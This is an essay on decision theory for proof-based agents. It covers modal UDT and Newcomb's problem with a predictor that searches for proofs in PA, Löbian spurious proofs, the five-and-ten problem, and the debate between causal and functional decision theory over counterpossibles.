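The same limit applies in Newcomb's problem. To win the million from the PA predictor, a modal decision theory has to one-box at world 0. It then can't win the million from a mirror-image predictor, which fills the box if and only if PA proves that the player two-boxes. Agents M and L both get only $1,000 from the mirror-image predictor, while a program hard-coded to two-box gets $1,001,000.

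The calculation by worlds shows that the obstacle remains even if the universes use stronger axioms. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests otherwise, claiming that PA+(N−1) would be enough with N possible actions and one universe that rewards each. But if the universes use PA+m, they all give the good outcome at every world from 0 to m, because PA+m has no lower worlds to check there. The agent therefore can't tell the universes apart at world m and takes the same action in all of them. Since PA+m doesn't exclude world m, the agent can win in at most one universe.

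The obstacle explains why modal UDT fails in Newcomb's problem when it tries two-boxing first, but the obstacle doesn't apply when modal UDT tries one-boxing first, because the agent then one-boxes at world 0.

### What a predictor may respond to

In the 2018 LessWrong post *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong asked whether the problem is fair when the agent can compute what a weaker predictor does. Leong started from the paper that introduced functional decision theory, a later relative of TDT and UDT. That paper argues that a problem that punishes everyone except followers of "alphabetical decision theory" is unfair, but that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on the player's decision. Leong accepted this argument but doubted that it covers a predictor that can predict only sufficiently simple agents, since the agent's algorithm then matters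 as well as its decision.

Slepnev also thought this problem didn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He had found no such class for ordinary programs without oracles, and called this an open question.

If these doubts are right, a predictor that looks for proofs tests how an agent reasons, and failing the test might not be a fault. One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* argues that hypothetical unfair tests give little evidence about which decision theory is good, because anyone can invent a test that favors a particular theory. This complaint is reasonable for evil problems but weaker against the PA predictor, which applies one rule to every player and makes no reference to any decision theory. M and L also act on proofs,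 and they win. Modal UDT also wins if we delete its searches for $1,001,000 and let it try one-boxing first. For ordinary programs that halt, the problem is as fair as the version with a simulating predictor.

Wei Dai disagreed with Leong, and proposed that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He traced Leong's example to a bargaining game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that the other player is a UDT agent and an excellent predictor can write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets less than the human despite being the better predictor. Leong, who had never claimed that unfair problems weren't worth considering, replied that real life can be unfair too, and that being too rational sometimes gives other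 players a reason to remove you from the game.

One can also argue that Newcomb's predictor was always meant to respond to the player's reasoning, since it makes its forecast before the player acts. On this view, a good agent should make itself predictable when that leads to a better outcome. Two-boxers have long complained that the problem rewards irrationality. One-boxers who reject that complaint in the original problem need a reason to accept it when the predictor uses proofs.

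One possible reason, which Skalse discusses, is that two agents face the same decision problem only if they have the same beliefs when they choose. This requirement would disqualify Skalse's own counterexample, because agents who follow different theories, and know which theory they follow, have different expectations about their own choices. But it would also disqualify ordinary comparisons in Newcomb's problem. Players who know their own theory can predict their own choice and infer what is in the box, so a one-boxer and a two-boxer would have different beliefs before choosing.

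Those who expect a good agent to cope still have to say with which problems. Dai argued that if one decision theory does well on problems like Leong's and another does well on the rest, a third could identify which kind of problem it faces and use the better of the two. Leong's intuition was that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. For modal decision theories, LaVictoire and Herreshoff's pair of universes supports Leong. Each universe has a program that wins in it, but a theory that tries to choose between the two programs must do so by searching for proofs, and it makes the same choice in both universes at world 0. This doesn't affect Dai's more modest suggestion to look for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems that agents will actually face.

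Jessica Taylor suggested making Leong's example fair by having the agent and predictor play it many times, with each able to see what happened in earlier rounds. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it eventually learns which policy the agent follows, whatever the agent's source code. It would also learn that the trusting player one-boxes, which PA can't prove.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes a theory that learns to one-box in this repeated version. The theory compares strategies by what each would earn if the environment contained that strategy in place of the agent. The post also proposes replacing extensionality with a "regret-free" condition. Roughly, an agent that optimizes for the environment it is in should never expect to do better by optimizing for a different one. The condition excludes an evil problem in which Omega hides $1,000 from the followers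 of one theory, but allows the version in which Omega hides it from whoever is choosing. The post acknowledges that the condition isn't adequate for general use, because some environments that satisfy it still systematically give some other decision theory less.

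## Whether a proved implication is a reason to take one box

Modal UDT's choices follow an argument with three premises:

1. It is provable that one-boxing implies $1,000,000.
2. No implication with a larger payout is provable for two-boxing.
3. One should take the action with the best provable implication.

If all three premises are true, one should one-box. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about what PA proves, so we can check them for each player. Premise 3 is a claim about rational choice.

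| Player | Predictor | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | What the player does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | Simulating | true | true | one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Modal UDT, one-boxing first | Searches for proofs in PA | false | true | takes its default action |
| M or L | Searches for proofs in PA | true | false | one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |

Premise 2 fails for M and L because of the spurious proof that two-boxing implies $1,001,000. It also fails for any other player that wins the million from the PA predictor, because the box is full only if PA proves that the player one-boxes, and PA then proves that two-boxing implies every payout. Premises 1 and 2 can both be true of a winner only if we ignore proofs above some length, or if the predictor's system is stronger than the player's. Otherwise, anyone who defends M's choice with this argument has to dismiss some provable implications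 as spurious, and needs a way to recognize them.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject premise 3. The implications that PA proves are material conditionals, meaning that "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. So if a player two-boxes, "one-boxing implies $1,000,000" and "one-boxing implies $0" are both true. Someone making a choice wants to know counterfactual conditionals, which are claims about what would happen if X were the case.

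*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) illustrates a related difference with a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we should suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

Requiring a proof doesn't turn a material conditional into a counterfactual one. PA proves "A1 implies F" for agent L, but it also proves F on its own. "If it rains, then 2 + 2 = 4" is also provable, but it isn't a reason to want rain.

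Causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe the standard way to do this with Judea Pearl's causal graphs. One cuts the links between the action and its causes, sets the action to the value in question, and works out the effects. Setting the action to two-boxing leaves the contents of the opaque box unchanged and adds $1,000 to the payoff.

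For M and L, whose box is full, this gives $1,001,000 for two-boxing. The spurious proof gives the same payout, but only by coincidence, since PA would also prove that two-boxing implies a billion dollars.

A recent defense of the causal view, *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), leads up to Newcomb's problem through a series of cases. In the first, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke. Smoking itself is harmless, so people who enjoy it should smoke, even though smokers get cancer more often. In the next case, the lesion affects people's decision rule instead of their desires. The case after that has a predictor that makes the same prediction for every participant, and the last is the standard problem. The paper challenges anyone who smokes in the first case and one-boxes in the last to say where the difference arises.

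### The functional reply

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the lesion from the predictor. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they show the same answer. When the agent imagines two-boxing, it should therefore imagine that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so someone deciding whether to smoke should hold the risk of cancer fixed.

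They support this with a thought experiment about binding commitments. A causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but wouldn't commit to giving up smoking before the cancer spreads. So even by causal standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters.

The reply depends on how the predictor works. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, and objects that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume a very different method. Programs that read source code are closer to what functional decision theorists have in mind. The simulating predictor fits the calculator comparison exactly, because it runs the agent's own code.

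The PA predictor is a harder case because it never computes the player's action, only whether PA proves that the player one-boxes. For ordinary programs that halt, and for M and L, PA proves this exactly when the player one-boxes. The trusting player, however, one-boxes without PA proving that it does, so it finds the box empty. To apply functional decision theory to modal UDT, we would have to suppose that it outputs "one-box" and then decide whether PA would prove this, which the calculator comparison doesn't settle.

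Supposing that a deterministic program outputs something else also raises a difficulty. Its output is a mathematical fact, so this is a counterpossible, a supposition that something impossible is true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if a conjecture were false, without knowing whether it is. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In a draft of the paper, they concede that every formulation they know of needs counterfactuals with logically impossible premises.

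### Schwarz's answer

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He asks us to imagine that the box is empty and that nothing we do can affect its contents. By the normal rules of English, if we took only that box, we would get an empty box. Schwarz grants that with a very reliable predictor there is a second reading, on which we reason backward from the choice to the forecast and conclude that we would get a million. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it supports two-boxing.

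He therefore recommends dropping functional decision theory's claims about what would happen if the agent took an act, since the theory's real question is what would be the case if it recommended that act. This makes the theory clearer but also easier to reject. A player facing two boxes can reply that it is choosing between boxes and has no control over what a theory recommends in general.

Schwarz also doubts that counterpossibles can do what the theory needs. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. If suppositions about a program's output work like this, everything follows from a false one. It would then be true that if the theory recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also true that the box would contain a million dollars.

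In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny (2018) gives examples from the theory of computation that suggest some counterpossibles are false. No algorithm decides which sentences of first-order logic are valid. It is true that if one did, there would also be an algorithm for the halting problem, but false that there would be one for arithmetical truth. These examples weaken the claim that anything follows from an impossible supposition. They don't show how to evaluate "if M had two-boxed", and an agent that acts on material implications in PA can't distinguish true counterpossibles from false ones.

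### Taking $5 instead of $10

Spurious implications can mislead an agent even when there is no predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the universe pays it whatever it takes. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent like this:

```
agent():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "agent() = 5 implies universe() = x,
         and agent() = 10 implies universe() = y"
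    if it finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                       return 10
```

The search can succeed, although one would expect it to fail and the agent to take the $10. To see how, let P be the sentence "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof with x > y and takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
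4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □P→P. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

The agent therefore finds such a proof and takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false, and thinking for longer wouldn't help the agent.

L wins the million by the same mechanism, except that the action its proof triggers is one-boxing.

### Which search rules are vulnerable

The agent that takes $5 doesn't follow premise 3. PA also proves that taking $10 yields $10, but the agent acts on a lower payout without checking for a higher one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out exactly when this kind of mistake happens. For each action, the agent in that paper goes through the possible payouts in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payout.

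Suppose the agent has a halting oracle and takes the $5 if there is a tie. Evaluating two search orders by worlds gives:

| Order in which the agent tries payouts | World 0 | World 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $5, $10 | records $0 for both bills, takes $5 | records $5 for the $5 bill and $0 for the $10 bill, takes $5 |
| $10, $5, $0 | records $10 for both bills, takes $5 | records $5 for the $5 bill and $10 for the $10 bill, takes $10 |

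At world 1, the agent has never taken the $10 bill at a lower world, so every payout for it is provable. An agent that starts with $0 records $0 and avoids the bill. No counterexample ever appears, so it takes $5 at every world. An agent that starts with $10 takes the bill and gets $10.

The Löbian argument requires PA to be able to show that the agent would find a proof of "taking $10 yields $0" before any proof of a higher payout. The existence of the first proof does not establish this order.

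Benson-Tilsen proves that each recorded payout is either the true one or the first one the agent tried. If PA proved a false payout for an action, it could also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, which would make every payout for it provable, including the first one tried. Starting with the highest possible payout for every action is therefore the only kind of search order that guarantees the best result whatever the true payouts are.

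Modal UDT satisfies this condition by searching through outcomes from best to worst, and the chicken rule has the same effect. If PA is sound, both prevent it from proving that the agent won't take a particular action, unless the agent gets the best outcome.

The theorem assumes that the problem is extensional and that PA can prove what each action pays. Neither assumption holds for modal UDT against the PA predictor, where searching through outcomes from best to worst doesn't win the million.

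Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the chicken rule, because an agent that uses it seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

Looking for short proofs first works in the simple five-and-ten problem, since the true payouts have very short proofs. But *Embedded Agency* points out that making the universe's code harder to analyze lengthens the true proofs and hardly changes the spurious ones. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a related failure in an agent that gets its proofs from a separate program. Although the agent checks each proof and follows it only if it is valid, the other program can still make it choose $5 over $10 by searching only for a proof that $5 is best, which it finds by Löb's theorem.

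### Ignoring actions that PA rules out

One repair is to ignore an implication if PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. *Third-person counterfactuals* does this by defining "action a leads to outcome u" to mean that PA proves that a implies u, and does not prove that the agent doesn't take a. If PA rules out the action, or proves no single outcome for it, the definition doesn't assign it an outcome.

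Applied to Newcomb's problem, the definition gives these results:

| Player and predictor | One-boxing leads to | Two-boxing leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT, simulating predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Modal UDT, one-boxing first, PA predictor | no answer | no answer |
| M or L, PA predictor | $1,000,000 | no answer |

The post proves that modal UDT takes the best action whenever the definition gives an answer for every action. This supports modal UDT's choice against the simulating predictor. For M and L, the definition removes the spurious $1,001,000 but gives no other payoff for two-boxing, so we can't say that one-boxing pays more than two-boxing would have.

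### A provable implication that looks wrong

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences from spurious ones. If PA has a much shorter proof that φ implies ψ than that φ implies not-ψ, then ψ should be what would really happen if φ were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes this with an agent similar to modal UDT:

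```
universe():
    if agent() = 1:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:                return 5

agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 implies universe() = 10":  return 1
    otherwise:                                           return 2
```

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that action 1 implies a payout of 0:

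1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and the payout isn't 0. The universe's code then shows that PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "action 1 implies 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that the payout is 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't prove "action 1 implies 0". So PA remains consistent if we add the supposition in line 1 as an axiom.
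5. PA plus that supposition has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent, so PA refutes the supposition.

The chain of worlds shows the same thing more quickly. At world 0 every search succeeds, so the agent takes action 1, but PA is inconsistent there and the payout is 0. At every later world, the search fails because world 0 is a counterexample, and the agent takes action 2 for a payout of 5. The agent takes action 1 only at world 0, so PA proves that taking action 1 implies a payout of 0.

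PA has no proof of any length that action 1 implies a payout other than 0, and it doesn't rule out action 1. The definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* therefore also gives the wrong answer here, that action 1 leads to 0.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a version in which PA proves both that action 1 implies 10 and that action 1 implies 0. If the agent searches only proofs up to length n, PA can prove that it takes action 2 by tracing its computation, and therefore that action 1 implies 10. This proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof that action 1 implies 0 needs only about log n symbols, so it is far shorter than the proof of the intuitively correct conclusion.

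*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding the axiom that PA is consistent and then comparing proof lengths. "Action 1 implies 10" then follows directly from the universe's code, while a proof that action 1 implies 0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer in the example above, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to the new version too.

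According to the original counterexample, the mistake is in line 2, which infers from the action that the proof search that caused it succeeded. Causal reasoning doesn't allow this step, because when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we shouldn't change our minds about what PA proves.

M's short derivation of "one-boxing implies the million" uses the same step, reasoning from M's one-boxing back to the proof that M must have found. If we forbid reasoning backward from actions to proof searches, we lose this support for premise 1, but if we allow it, we need another reason to reject the conclusion that taking action 1 would make PA inconsistent. One-boxers can say that the predictor responds to M's code, whereas PA's consistency doesn't depend on any agent. That seems right, but it relies on a notion of dependence that provability in PA doesn't capture.

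### What Soares and Fallenstein conclude

Modal UDT's procedure gives bad advice about programs with a fixed action built in. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that it isn't obvious that the logical implications of an action are the right way to formalize what would happen if the agent took it. In their longer paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, they ask what it would mean for a fixed program to choose something else, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

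Replacing implications with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the expected payout given that action is undefined, because computing it means dividing by zero. Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the result can be misleading. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to be a disaster, so it keeps going left.

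Soares and Fallenstein think a better theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty, where an agent knows a program's code but not its output, might help. They leave open whether a satisfactory general account of counterpossibles exists, but they are optimistic that further work on decision theory will bring progress.

### What Löb's theorem adds to the case for one-boxing

Causal and functional decision theorists can agree on everything Löb's theorem proves about L, and on which program to submit if the predictor hasn't read it yet. Submitting L causes the box to be full, and submitting a program with two-boxing built in causes it to be empty, so causal decision theory recommends L too. They disagree about the choice itself once the box is full, and Löb's theorem doesn't settle that disagreement. A causal decision theorist says that L would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, while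 a functional decision theorist says that if L's code had led it to take both, the box would have been empty.

Löb's theorem implies that a program will take both boxes if it is written to two-box if and only if PA proves that it two-boxes. The program gets $1,000 from the PA predictor, and nobody would offer this result as an argument for two-boxing.
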